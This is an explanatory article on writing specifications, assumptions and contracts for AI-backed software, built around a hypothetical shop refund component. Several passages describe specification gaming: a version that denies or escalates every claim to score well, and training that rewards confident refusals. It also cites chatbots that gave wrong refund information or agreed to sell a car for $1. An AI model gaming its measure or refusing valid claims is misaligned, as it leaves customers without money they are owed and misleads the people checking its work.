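# Specifying deterministic, constrained behaviour for AI-backed software components

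## Specifications and what changes when a component is learned

A specification is a written statement of what software must do, under which conditions, and how to tell whether it did. It may be a page of ordinary English or a set of logical formulas that a computer can check. Engineers write specifications so that others can use, test or replace a component without studying its insides. Traditionally, a programmer turned the specification into code, and anyone who doubted the result could read the code line by line.

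Many programs now contain AI-backed components, whose output comes from a machine-learning model and the ordinary code around it. No line of code determines what such a component returns. Its owners still need to specify what it must and must never do, but the established methods for doing so apply only partly.

At a Dagstuhl seminar in September 2025, researchers in software engineering and formal methods found that they did not agree on what a specification is, as Chechik, Kang and colleagues report in *Specification Engineering*. Some meant a particular kind of document that describes expected behaviour, while others counted nearly every product of software work, including code. Instead of defining the term, they ended up discussing the properties a specification can have, such as whether it is formal or whether people can read it.

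### Preconditions and postconditions

Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced a compact notation for specifications, now written {P} C {Q}. It means that if the precondition P is true when the program C starts, and C finishes, then the postcondition Q is true afterwards.

Hoare's example is a routine that divides one whole number by another through repeated subtraction. Given x and y, neither of them negative, it sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. As long as y is no larger than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. With x = 17 and y = 5, r runs through 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q climbs from 0 to 3, and there the loop stops, because 5 is larger than 2. The postcondition is:

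x = r + y × q, and r < y

In the example, 17 = 2 + 5 × 3. Hoare proved from a few axioms of arithmetic and a few rules about program statements that the routine satisfies this postcondition for every pair of inputs on which it finishes. Testing cannot establish this for every pair. Hoare observed that a programmer who has tried a reasonable variety of cases simply comes to believe that the program will always work.

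The words "on which it finishes" matter. Hoare gave his routine no precondition, and if y is 0 the loop subtracts nothing forever. The formula remains true all the same, since it covers only runs that end. Hoare pointed out that his rules offered no proof of termination, and he called the postcondition necessary but not sufficient for correctness. Adding the precondition y > 0 closes the hole and moves a duty onto the caller: someone who asks for a division by zero has no claim on the result. (Later work generalised this bargain into contracts of assumption and guarantee.)

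### Requirements, assumptions and the specification between them

Software can meet its specification exactly and still produce a disaster. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, put many such failures down to mistakes about the world around the machine. With the computer scientist Pamela Zave he had worked out a framework in which requirements concern that surrounding world and nothing else. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary, takes three definitions from their joint paper of 1997:

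- A requirement, R, is a property that the customer wants the surroundings to have because of the machine.
- A domain assumption, D, is a property that the surroundings have regardless of the machine.
- A specification, S, is a property that programmers can implement directly and that helps to bring about the requirement.

The three must stand in this relation:

D, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows by deduction from D and S, with no further knowledge of the world. Jackson, who wrote E where later authors write D, deliberately called this an entailment. An ordinary "if D and S, then R" would be another claim about the world that someone would have to check.

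His worked case is a lift. The passenger's requirement is that the car should stop at the right floor, but the controller can only switch a motor and read sensors. The specification therefore covers only switches and sensors: set the motor to "up", start it, wait for the floor's sensor to come on, then cut the motor. Two facts about the equipment link this specification to the requirement. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops, so it ends up a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. Suppose that wear lets the car coast for 12 inches. Passengers then face a step of nearly four inches even though the controller still meets S, so the fault lies in D.

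A learned component weakens both terms on the left of the relation. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, argue that S is often underspecified, because the behaviour comes from data, and that D often stays implicit. They tested a simulated car with a learned pedestrian detector and a conventional brake controller, varying the weather and the pedestrians' size, clothing and direction. The car failed to brake properly in cases that included small children, people crossing from left to right, and poor weather. The system was dependable only where assumptions such as pedestrians being adult-sized held, and nobody had written these into D.

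### What to do, and how to check it

*Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) divides the specification of a task into two parts: a statement specification, which describes what the task should accomplish, and a solution specification, which describes how to verify a result. In conventional software, a requirements document is usually the statement specification and a set of tests is the solution specification.

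Sometimes one sentence both states a task clearly and gives people a way to check the answer. "Solve x³ − x = 0" is a clear instruction, and anyone can check an answer by putting it back into the equation. "What is the longest river in the world?" is just as clear, but a person who needs to ask cannot tell from the question that "Mississippi" is wrong. "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" is unclear and also gives the asker no way to check the answer. There is a Venice in California and a Paris in Texas, and the asker has not specified car or plane. Adding those details would make the instruction clear, but the asker still could not check the answer from the question.

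A clause that nobody can check has little force, so *The Anatomy of Software Requirements* (Meyer, Bruel and colleagues, 2019) defines a requirement through a property that an actual system either has or lacks, and recommends wording that can be tested. For example, "Query response time shall be one millisecond or less" can be tested, unlike "The query shall be processed in real time."

A specification can be clear without requiring the same output every time. Stoica and colleagues give the example of a queue with random arrivals at an average rate λ and random service at an average rate μ. This specification is unambiguous and determines how busy the server will be (λ/μ), although nobody can predict the next arrival. A tester has to check it with statistics instead of a single run. A specification therefore needs separate clauses for whether an output is correct and whether it is repeatable.

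### How a learned component produces its output

Machine learning replaces the step in which a programmer turns a specification into code. Developers collect examples, each an input paired with the output they want, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs come close to those in the examples. This fits a function to a finite set of examples, and developers hope the function also does well on other inputs.

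A language model is the kind of model behind chatbots. Its developers train it first on very large amounts of text, to predict how a passage continues, and then on examples and ratings of good answers. It handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it produces an answer one token at a time. At each step the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, appends it to the text and repeats the process, until it draws a token that marks the end. The conversion is:

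probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that the developer chooses. An invented example, used from here on, shows its effect. An online shop builds a refund component that takes in a customer's message and the order record, and returns a decision (approve, deny or escalate to a member of staff), an amount and a reason. Suppose that the model is about to write the decision, that each of the three words is a single token, and that their scores are 2 for "approve", 1 for "deny" and 0 for "escalate", with all other tokens negligible. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 "approve" rises to 87%, and at T = 2 it falls to 51%. As T approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 100%. Many services treat a setting of zero as "always take the top token", but that alone does not make a running service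 repeatable.

Because the exponential function never reaches zero, every token keeps some probability at any temperature above zero unless software removes it. Instructions to a model can make a forbidden answer very unlikely, but they cannot make it impossible.

Those instructions are part of the prompt, the text that the model receives. Stoica and colleagues point out that a conventional program gets its specification through the programmer and its input at run time, whereas a prompt contains both. Their example is "Sort the following numbers in ascending order", followed by the numbers. In the refund component, the model receives the shop's policy and the customer's message as one sequence of tokens. Markers can show where the policy ends and the message begins, but they are also tokens in that sequence.

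So far the shop has written down only the types of what goes in and what comes out:

refund: (message, order record) → (decision, amount, reason)

It will add the clauses one at a time.

### Complete and partial specifications

How much can those clauses settle? Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, give a definition that makes the question exact. Let F be the function that a component computes. A specification is a pair of conditions, pre and post, and F satisfies it if

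for every input I: I ⊨ pre ⇒ (I, F(I)) ⊨ post

where ⊨ stands for "satisfies". Every legal input, meaning every input that satisfies pre, must have at least one permitted output. If each has exactly one, the specification is complete and defines the component's behaviour fully. A partial specification may permit several.

Hoare's specification of division is complete once y > 0 is a precondition. For 17 and 5, it permits only quotient 3 and remainder 2. Without the condition r < y, it would permit four answers, including quotient 0 and remainder 17. A routine that always returned quotient 0 and remainder x would satisfy this weakened specification for every input.

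No one can write a complete specification for the refund component. A customer who paid £40 for a lamp writes that the shade arrived cracked and asks what the shop can do. One experienced clerk would return the £40, another would offer £15 and let the customer keep the lamp, and a third would ask a colleague. Nothing in the message or the order record determines which response is correct. But it is easy to write a rule that no refund may exceed the price paid. For this order, the rule allows 4,001 amounts in whole pence, from £0 to £40, and excludes any larger refund whatever the message contains.

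Salay and Czarnecki, writing about cars, show the same pattern with a classifier that must decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian. A sufficient condition identifies an object as a pedestrian if it has a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, suitably connected, and is standing up. A necessary condition rules out anything eight feet tall or more. They say both conditions hold "with high likelihood". Neither condition settles whether a person in a wheelchair is a pedestrian, so that classification depends on the trained model alone.

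They also allow rules that compare two runs. If g is a change to the input that should not matter, then F(g(I)) should equal F(I). For example, a pedestrian who appears one pixel further to the right should still be classified as a pedestrian. In the shop, replacing one customer's name with another should not change the decision. Such a rule can expose a fault that neither output would reveal by itself, and applying it doesn't require knowing the right decision.

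Defining the terms used in the rules is a harder problem. Defining "pedestrian" in terms of legs and arms doesn't solve it, because nobody can fully define a leg in terms of pixels either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. The rule "If the message reports damage, approve" has the same weakness, since somebody or something must first decide whether a message reports damage. "The amount may not exceed the price paid" avoids the problem because it compares two numbers that the program already holds. Jackson made the same distinction long before language models. He wrote that people may argue over whether one car hit another, but there is no uncertainty about whether someone hit a key on a keyboard, because engineers designed the keyboard to remove that uncertainty.

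### Why full verification is out of reach

The central difficulty with AI-backed components is a short argument:

1. Developers turn to a model where nobody can write the full rule for the right output.
2. To verify a component fully is to show that it returns the right output for every legal input, which takes a full rule to compare it with.
3. So nobody can fully verify the component.

Salay and Czarnecki accept the first premise for perception and turn it into a rule for car makers. Engineers should program any safety requirement they can specify completely, and may train a model only when they can't. Given suitable sensors, they should program "detect obstacles within 10 meters", but they may train a model to "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", because nobody has a complete set of conditions for being a pedestrian. The premise is too strong, though, as a description of how people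 use language models. Sorting a list has an exact rule, and people still give such jobs to a chatbot because a prompt is easier to write than a program. The argument doesn't apply in those cases, and the sensible response is usually to write the program.

One might attack the second premise by treating the training examples as the rule. Salay and Czarnecki reject this, I think rightly.

The training examples are finite, whereas a specification covers a potentially unlimited set of cases. Dangerous situations are rare, so the examples tend to under-represent them. The inputs in use can also drift from those in training.

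Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much the lack of a specification limits verification and testing. ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, prescribes 83 software methods, and they judged which of the verification and testing methods among them would still work, giving more weight to those the standard recommends more strongly. Without a specification, about half of each group remains usable, even if engineers can understand the model's inner workings. With a specification but an opaque model, only 26% of the verification methods remain usable, but 97% of the testing methods do. These figures rest on the two researchers' own judgement of each method, but they suggest that a team that cannot inspect its model still benefits greatly from specifying as much as it can.

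The argument's conclusion therefore stands, but it applies only to full verification. Partial specifications are often available. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Ekaterina Komendantskaya of Heriot-Watt University addressed what her field calls the problem of the missing specification, and said that the rest of the system often supplies one. Engineers may know the distance at which a car becomes unsafe, or the dose at which a drug becomes unsafe, without knowing the ideal output for every sensor reading.

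Salay and Czarnecki list several uses for such knowledge. It can guide the choice of training data and model, be used in the training itself, provide a standard for checking the finished model, and catch bad outputs during operation. A shop that rents its model from a vendor has little say over the training, but it can test the model and check every reply. For example, it can reject a £400 refund on a £40 lamp by comparing the two amounts when the reply arrives, without proving anything about all possible messages.

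Engineers can also shrink the part of a component that needs a model. Salay and Czarnecki suggest splitting the component so that ordinary code handles whatever has an exact rule, or replacing a vague requirement with a stricter, exact one. For example, a requirement that a car avoid pedestrians can be replaced with one that it avoid all obstacles. The substitution fails when the car must hit one of two obstacles, because then it matters which is a person.

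A partial specification leaves open the choice among permitted outputs. A refund component can wrongly deny a valid claim without breaking a limit on the amount. It can also stay within the limit by escalating every message it receives, like the division routine that never divides.

### Ambiguity as defect and as strength

Stoica and colleagues treat most of the remaining vagueness as a problem that engineering can solve. Their list of failures includes an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about a refund, which the airline eventually had to honour, and a Chevrolet chatbot that agreed to sell a late-model car for $1. To prevent failures like the car sale, they propose a rule for valid offers, such as a minimum price, and a monitor that checks each offer against it. For vague prompts, they propose running the same prompt several times and comparing the results. If asked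 for a program that counts the word "The" in a file, a model may produce some versions that are case-sensitive and some that are not, and the user can see from the difference what the prompt left out. They admit that this method can raise false alarms, because a clear question can have more than one correct answer, such as two equally fast routes.

Yet the same authors call ambiguity one of the main strengths of language models, because it lets people describe almost any task in their own words. Someone who wants a poem about a white horse in Shakespeare's style may not know what a good one looks like until they read it. The Dagstuhl participants were similarly divided. They thought informal prompts were a poor way to specify complex software, but one working group described AI as built for vague problems, and many expected that traditional specification methods would need rethinking to suit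 the loose, conversational way developers now work.

Much of this disagreement goes away once we identify what is vague. The shop uses a model so that it can accept vague messages from customers, such as "lamp came broken, not happy". It gains nothing from vagueness about what "approve" means or how large a refund may be, and ordinary code can settle both. But the shop has not decided whether a cracked shade is worth £15 or £40, and no wording of the prompt will help until it does.

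## Stating what the component is for

Whether the shop should refund £15 or £40 for a cracked lampshade depends on what it wants its refunds to achieve. A component's purpose is the use and the result it exists for. A first attempt at stating the refund component's purpose might be that customers with a valid claim get their money back without waiting for staff, and the shop does not pay claims that its policy excludes.

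People often write a function or a requirement under the heading "purpose" instead. "Takes a message and an order record and returns a decision, an amount and a reason" describes the component's function, but it would be just as true of a component that always answers "deny". "Nine out of ten customers receive a decision within a minute" is a measurable requirement, but the shop could meet it by deciding at random. The training objective is even further from the component's purpose, because a language model's developers trained it to predict text and produce answers that raters liked, without ever seeing the shop's returns policy.

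One function can also serve several purposes, and a tester has to look for different errors in each case. If a clerk reads the component's output and makes the decision, a wrong "approve" wastes a few seconds of the clerk's time. If the component pays customers directly, the same mistake costs £40. If the marketing department runs it over last year's messages to count how many lamps arrived broken, wrong amounts don't matter.

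### From a purpose to requirements that someone can check

A purpose is usually too broad to test directly. In goal modelling, engineers put it at the top of a diagram and break it into narrower goals, until each goal is the job of one person, device or piece of software. Bennaceur and colleagues use the goal-modelling method KAOS for the braking system of their simulated car. The top goal is that pedestrians cross safely, and it is broken into two narrower goals. The learned detector is responsible for always detecting the crossing, and the brake controller is responsible for always braking when the crossing is detected. The diagram also records a fact about the world that both goals depend on, which is that the crossing is visible. Smooth braking appears as a "soft" goal, which engineers try to achieve as far as they can.

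At every step, the lower goals and the recorded facts should together guarantee the goal above them, as D and S should guarantee R. Engineers can find missing goals by checking this. Suppose the shop breaks its purpose into three goals: the model identifies what the customer is claiming, ordinary code applies the policy, and the payment service sends the money. All three can be met while a customer whose claim was escalated to staff waits a month. The shop therefore needs a fourth goal, that staff answer escalated claims within a day, which the component cannot achieve.

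KAOS also has a name for whatever defeats a goal: an obstacle. Fog is an obstacle to detection. With conventional software, engineers can often find obstacles by thinking through the design. Nobody can do that for a detector whose rules came from data, so Bennaceur and colleagues propose a framework, REAL, in which engineers search for obstacles by experiment:

1. They write a grammar of possible scenes, each with an actor, an environment and a behaviour.
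2. An evolutionary algorithm generates scenes from the grammar and favours those in which the car collides, brakes late or brakes for nothing.
3. Engineers discard failures outside the intended conditions, such as those in extreme fog, and group the rest into obstacles.
4. They change the system, the requirement or the stated assumptions, and search again.

In the last step, the stated purpose helps engineers judge whether a revised requirement fixes the problem. A team whose car hits children could change the requirement to "the car brakes for adults", which would remove every recorded failure from the list. The car would still hit children, so it would not meet the goal at the top of the diagram, that pedestrians cross safely. REAL does not automate this judgement, and its designers leave it to engineers and the people the system affects.

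In the braking study, the detector consistently missed children. Retraining it on 1,000 labelled examples of children cut collisions in the previously failing scenes from 100% to 0% and raised successful braking in 50% fog from 0% to 100%. Retraining it on 50 hand-labelled failures made almost no difference. Changing the ordinary code and leaving the detector alone worked nearly as well as the full retraining. When the controller began to brake gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85%, the car hit children in 2 of 25 runs.

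These numbers are less reliable than they look, because the fog experiment that exposed the problem had only five runs for each type of pedestrian, and the retraining examples came from the same simulator as the tests. No outside stakeholders took part, although the framework relies on their judgement. Bennaceur and colleagues also say their evaluation could not show whether REAL works better than another way of handling requirements. It does show that engineers can trace a failure to a particular goal and use that goal to choose a repair.

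### Meeting the measure and missing the purpose

A component can pass every written test and still fail at its purpose. This can happen through specification gaming, in which an optimisation process finds behaviour that satisfies the measure but defeats its purpose. The process may be a training algorithm, or just a developer trying many prompts and keeping the one that scores best.

Suppose the shop scores each version of its component by the number of messages it closes without help from staff. Out of 100 messages, 60 contain valid claims, 30 contain invalid ones and 10 need a person. A careful version scores 90, but a version that denies everything scores 100, even though it turns away 60 customers who are owed money.

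The danger grows when the score is also used to train the model. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model towards those that score well. Stoica and colleagues describe a reward model, which supplies such scores, as a weak form of solution specification, and stress that it must be precise enough to evaluate answers automatically. If the reward model overrates confident refusals, training will produce more of them.

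In the braking study, a detector's measured score improved without serving the aim. This is a milder problem than gaming, since no optimiser exploited the score. Bennaceur and colleagues replaced the small detector with a larger version. Average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late when pedestrians were close. They blame the larger detector's speed, as it took 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62. That explanation seems weak, because a car at 50 km/h travels only about two centimetres in the extra time. Whatever the cause, anyone choosing between the two detectors by precision alone would have picked the larger one and still had a car that braked late.

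Underspecification is a different problem, in which a good version and a bad version score the same on the measure, and which one the developers get depends on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues described it in a 2020 paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, which requirements researchers still cite.

In *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025) worked with two Siemens engineers on a learned detector of cooling faults in electric motors. The detector reads temperature, magnetic flux and vibration. A broken fan blade shakes the motor and reduces the airflow, so vibration and overheating tend to occur together. If they always do in the recordings used for training and testing, one model may learn to rely on temperature and flux, another on vibration alone, and both will get perfect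 test scores. In a factory, the second model will raise a false alarm when something shakes the motor without harming the cooling, and it will miss a blocked air vent that causes no shaking.

The engineers' original requirement, that an alarm should sound when the cooling system is abnormal, does not indicate this. Heyn and colleagues therefore drew a diagram of cause and effect in the motor and used it to derive narrower requirements. The training data must include mechanical faults that cause vibration but no cooling fault, and the model must not classify on vibration alone. They also asked for data from different room temperatures, since a sudden change in room temperature can look like a fault. Their paper is a proposal and compares no trained models, so it does not show how much these requirements would improve a detector.

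The small pedestrian detector had the same architecture before and after retraining, but in the scenes that had previously failed, one version led to a collision every time and the other never did. This isn't a strict case of underspecification, because Bennaceur and colleagues did not report whether the two versions scored equally on a general test. But a single average score can easily hide the fact that a detector always fails to detect a particular group of people.

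### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

In the European Union, a statement of purpose can also determine a company's legal duties. The AI Act of 2024 distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems or have them developed and then supply them under their own name, from deployers, who use them professionally. Article 3(12), as it appears on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions. The provider's statements in the instructions, advertising and sales material, and technical documentation establish this purpose, so sales claims are part of the specification. Article 3(18) defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so measuring performance in the Act's sense requires knowing what the system is for.

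Most of the duties that depend on this definition concern high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 9* text, providers must analyse the risks of using a system for its intended purpose and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside that purpose that may result from ordinary human behaviour. Before selling the system, they must test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance to suit its purpose. Under the Commission's *Article 13* text, the instructions must state the purpose, the accuracy a deployer can expect, and any known circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. A later change to the purpose covered by the provider's assessment legally counts as a substantial modification.

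None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amends the Act, sets them to start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case (2026).

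The Omnibus did not change the definition of intended purpose, but it limited the term "safety function" to components whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A provider cannot escape the rules just by leaving safety out of the description, because a component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

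The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation, would make it risky for a vendor to keep the purpose vague in order to sell to everyone. According to the passage quoted in Smith's *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* (2026), a system's intended purpose will include high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warns that an exclusion in the terms of service may not be enough when the marketing mentions fields such as recruitment. Software sold only for deciding refunds is unlikely to be high-risk, but if the vendor advertised it as able to "decide any request from customers or staff", the draft could bring hiring decisions within its intended purpose.

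### What a stated purpose binds

Stating a model's purpose in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will stay within it. The Chevrolet chatbot was there for customer service, but it still agreed to sell a car for $1. The statement does change the probabilities of the model's answers, because it is part of the text the model processes, and Stoica and colleagues hold that a less ambiguous statement makes a correct output more likely.

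A stated purpose binds people rather than the software. Engineers can use it to decide which errors to look for, buyers can see which uses to avoid, and a court or regulator can hold the owner to it. Under the draft guidelines, a provider may avoid the high-risk category by consistently excluding recruitment in all its documents, even if the unchanged model would rank job applicants for anyone who pasted in their CVs.

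From 2 December 2026, the EU's Omnibus bans certain AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if generating such material is the system's intended purpose. Whatever purpose it states, the provider also breaks the ban if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council list refusal training, output controls, content filters and usage restrictions among the possible safeguards. Whether a deployer breaks the ban depends on the purpose for which it actually uses the system.

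Likewise, the stated purpose of a small component in a shop limits what it does at run time only where another clause turns part of that purpose into a check or removes one of the component's capabilities.

### A purpose clause for the refund component

Here is a clause of the sort that often appears in project documents:

> The refund component uses AI to handle customer requests fairly and efficiently and to improve customer satisfaction.

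A tester can reject almost nothing with it. Denying every claim is efficient, approving every claim improves satisfaction, and "customer requests" covers everything from a missing parcel to a question about wiring. A better clause might read:

> The component decides refund claims for goods from the shop's website that arrived damaged, never arrived or came back unused, so that customers with a valid claim get a decision without waiting for staff. It applies the returns policy of 1 September 2026 and escalates every claim that the policy does not settle. It does not give product advice or decide claims for injury. Each month, a clerk who has not seen its decisions judges 500 claims that the policy settles. The component may decide at most 10 of these wrongly and escalate at most 50.

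The version that denies everything now fails as soon as the sample contains 11 valid claims. A component that escalates everything also fails, with 500 escalations against a limit of 50. If a customer asks whether the lamp is safe to rewire and the component says yes, the tester can reject the answer without knowing anything about lamps. If the policy doesn't cover partial refunds, £15 and £40 are both wrong answers for the cracked shade, and "escalate" is the right one. The clause leaves that decision to the shop, which can change the right answer by amending its policy.

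The shop could stay within the monthly limit even if all ten permitted errors fell on customers who write in broken English, just as the car's failures fell on children. To rule this out, the shop has to sample those messages separately and give them their own limit. The clause also wouldn't stop a £400 refund on a £40 lamp, which the clerk might find only at the end of the month, after the money had been paid out.

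## Stating the assumptions about inputs and surroundings

Whether the component stays within the limit of 10 wrong decisions in 500 claims depends on which claims it receives. It might meet the limit easily with short English messages about lamps and far exceed it in the month the shop opens a German website. The component would not have changed, but an assumption everyone had made about the claims would no longer hold.

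An assumption is a condition on the inputs or surroundings that the specification relies on and the component does not bring about, such as "Customers write in English." A constraint limits what the component may accept, return or do. "The component processes only messages in English" is a constraint, and somebody has to write the code that rejects other messages. A requirement describes a result the shop wants outside the component, such as "Customers with a valid claim get a decision without waiting for staff." The three differ in who has to make them true. Customers make this assumption true, the component has to keep to the constraint, and the requirement depends on customers, the component, the payment service and staff together.

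Requirements often contain assumptions that are not labelled as such. In the full wording that Heyn and colleagues record, the Siemens engineers' alarm requirement applies only in an indoor environment. That condition is an assumption, so the engineers make no promise about a detector that a customer bolts to a pump in a field.

### The assume-guarantee contract

Engineers pair an assumption A with a guarantee G and call the pair (A, G) an assume-guarantee contract. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, define exactly when a system with learned parts, such as a car or a drone, satisfies one. They describe each run as a trace τ, which lists the states of the system and its surroundings moment by moment. Then:

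τ ⊨ (A, G) exactly when τ ⊨ (A ⇒ G)

The implication A ⇒ G is false only when A is true and G is false. If A is "the message is in English" and G is "the decision follows the returns policy", a wrong decision on an English message breaks the contract. Any decision on a German message satisfies it, however large the refund, because the contract is then vacuously true.

The guarantee therefore does not apply when an assumption is false. The component may still handle German well, but the contract does not require it to. The definition also lets owners satisfy any contract easily by assuming more. If the shop assumed that every message is honest, complete and correctly spelled, it could honour its guarantee while routinely giving customers wrong decisions. If two of its assumptions contradicted each other, any program would satisfy the contract.

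Contracts also establish what each supplier is responsible for. Vin and colleagues simulate a car that must brake for the vehicle ahead. The radar's maker guarantees an accurate distance if that vehicle has a certain minimum width, and the laser sensor's maker guarantees one if there is no rain or snow. The car also has a learned camera system, which comes with no guarantee. The car uses the middle of the three readings. When both makers' assumptions hold, at least two readings are accurate, so the middle one is accurate too, whatever the camera returns. These conditions covered 35% of the simulated situations, and the carmaker had to test the rest itself.

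### Contracts that hold with a probability

No shop can promise the right decision on every English message, so its contract needs a probability. Vin and colleagues start from a distribution T, which gives the probability of each possible trace, and add up the probabilities of the traces that satisfy the contract C:

P(T ⊨ C) = Σ P(τ), over all traces τ that satisfy C

Nobody knows this number for a learned component, so testers look for a lower bound. A verification procedure V takes T and a confidence level c and returns such a bound. It is sound if

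P[V(T, c) ≤ P(T ⊨ C)] ≥ c

If testers repeated a sound procedure many times, at least a fraction c of the bounds would be no higher than the true probability. Suppose the shop draws 500 messages at random and the component satisfies the contract on all of them. The standard calculation, which Vin and colleagues also use, then gives a lower bound of 99.1% at 99% confidence.

The bound is only as good as T. For example, Vin and colleagues state that their bound holds for the simulated system, and they leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. Similarly, a shop that samples last year's messages gets a bound for last year's messages. Applying that bound to next year's messages requires the further assumption that they will resemble last year's, which the formula does not include.

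The formula also counts every run that violates the assumption as a success. Suppose the contract assumes that messages are in English, but only 100 of 1,000 are, and the component gets 30 of those wrong. Only 30 of the 1,000 runs break the contract, so it holds with a probability of 97%. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the share of executions satisfying the assumption that also satisfy the guarantee, which here is 70%. This second figure is the one that matters to a customer who writes in English. Anyone who puts a percentage into a contract should state which of the two it is.

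### Five assumptions for the refund component

Ordinary code relies on assumptions too, for instance that the disk has space left. A learned component needs further ones. The shop writes five clauses, each worded so that someone can find out whether it holds:

> A1. Each message is in English, has at most 3,000 characters and concerns one order from the shop's UK website.
>
> A2. Each week, the shares of messages about damaged goods, missing parcels and unused returns are each within 10 percentage points of their shares in the shop's 2,000 test messages.
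>
> A3. Only the shop's own software writes the instructions and the order record. Anyone may have written the customer's message, for any reason.
>
> A4. During tests, the component can connect only to the model vendor's service and to a test copy of the order database.
>
> A5. The vendor serves the model version the shop tested, under the identifier in the test report.

A1 describes the operating conditions, A2 the likeness to known data, A3 the authorship of the input and A4 the isolation of the surroundings.

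A5 pins the model version so that the vendor cannot replace the model without the shop noticing. Vin and colleagues warn that even small changes from further training can invalidate every analysis done so far. If the vendor updated the model under an unchanged name, the shop's test results would describe a model it no longer used, and the same message might get a different reply. The shop can compare the identifier in each reply with the one in its report, but it can't inspect the model itself, so A5 depends on the vendor reporting the version accurately.

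### Operating conditions

Car makers call the conditions in A1 an operational design domain, meaning the operating conditions under which a system is specifically designed to function. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and car companies and research institutes, takes the term from the car industry's standard SAE J3016. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022) gives examples that include closed roads, the weather, and the presence of pedestrians or animals.

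Bensalem and colleagues extend the idea to agents, systems that use a language model to plan and carry out actions. They treat the domain as a certified subset of the world states the agent could encounter. It covers time of day, access rights and privacy as well as geometry and sensors. Every later guarantee lapses outside the domain, even if the agent can physically continue.

The paper's example is a robot that a caregiver sends to three rooms to check on people and bring water. One room is off limits because of a clinical procedure, so the robot must skip it. The corridor to another room is dim but still inside the domain, as long as the robot stays below a set speed. The robot is either allowed to act or not, but when it is, the conditions determine its level of autonomy, the actions open to it and the time before its next checkpoint. The position paper sketches this design but doesn't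 show that it works. A shop can still use the idea with little effort. For example, for two weeks after a change of policy, the refund component could draft decisions for a clerk without paying any refunds itself.

Teams easily forget that the volume of work is also an operating condition. Delseny and colleagues imagine a recognition system that fails on one obstacle in a thousand. In a city, where it meets one obstacle a minute, it fails 0.06 times an hour, or about once every 17 hours. On a country road with one obstacle an hour, it fails once every 1,000 hours. A promise about failures per hour is therefore useless unless it states how often the system is assumed to meet obstacles.

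### Training data as an unwritten specification

Salay and Czarnecki had good reason to deny that training examples can fully specify a component. Delseny and colleagues insist that the dataset is still part of the specification. The two positions are compatible, because the examples shape what the component will do, including in ways nobody intended.

One well-known classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It had learned from its training photographs that wolves stand in snow, an assumption no engineer wrote down. Gaps in the data also create assumptions. If the shop's examples include no message from a customer who writes broken English, the shop has in effect assumed that such customers don't exist.

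Delseny and colleagues conclude that a dataset must meet the same demands as written clauses, such as correctness, completeness and consistency. It should also be representative, containing the key characteristics of the real inputs in similar proportions, but no one can demonstrate this without knowing the distribution of the real inputs. The difficulty varies greatly with the task. They describe a collection of nearly 90,000 mammograms that all show the same part of the body. These images differ mainly in known factors such as age and body size, so engineers can sample by those factors. They consider a similar approach futile for video of open streets unless engineers severely restrict the domain.

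The white paper's working group could not agree on whether both the training and test data must be representative, or only the test data. Relaxing the requirement for training data would save effort, but teams would lose one layer of checking and might discover a weak dataset late.

Mattioli and colleagues propose specifying the dataset itself. Engineers derive a list of attributes from the operational design domain, describe each example by those attributes and make sure that the examples cover the combinations. The refund component might have three kinds of claim, three price bands, and fluent or broken English, which makes 18 combinations. Requiring at least 50 test messages for each would bring the total to at least 900. A combination with no messages reveals an unstated assumption, and the shop can either add messages for it or exclude such messages in A1. The shop rents its model and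 never sees the vendor's training data, but it can still use this method because it controls its own test messages.

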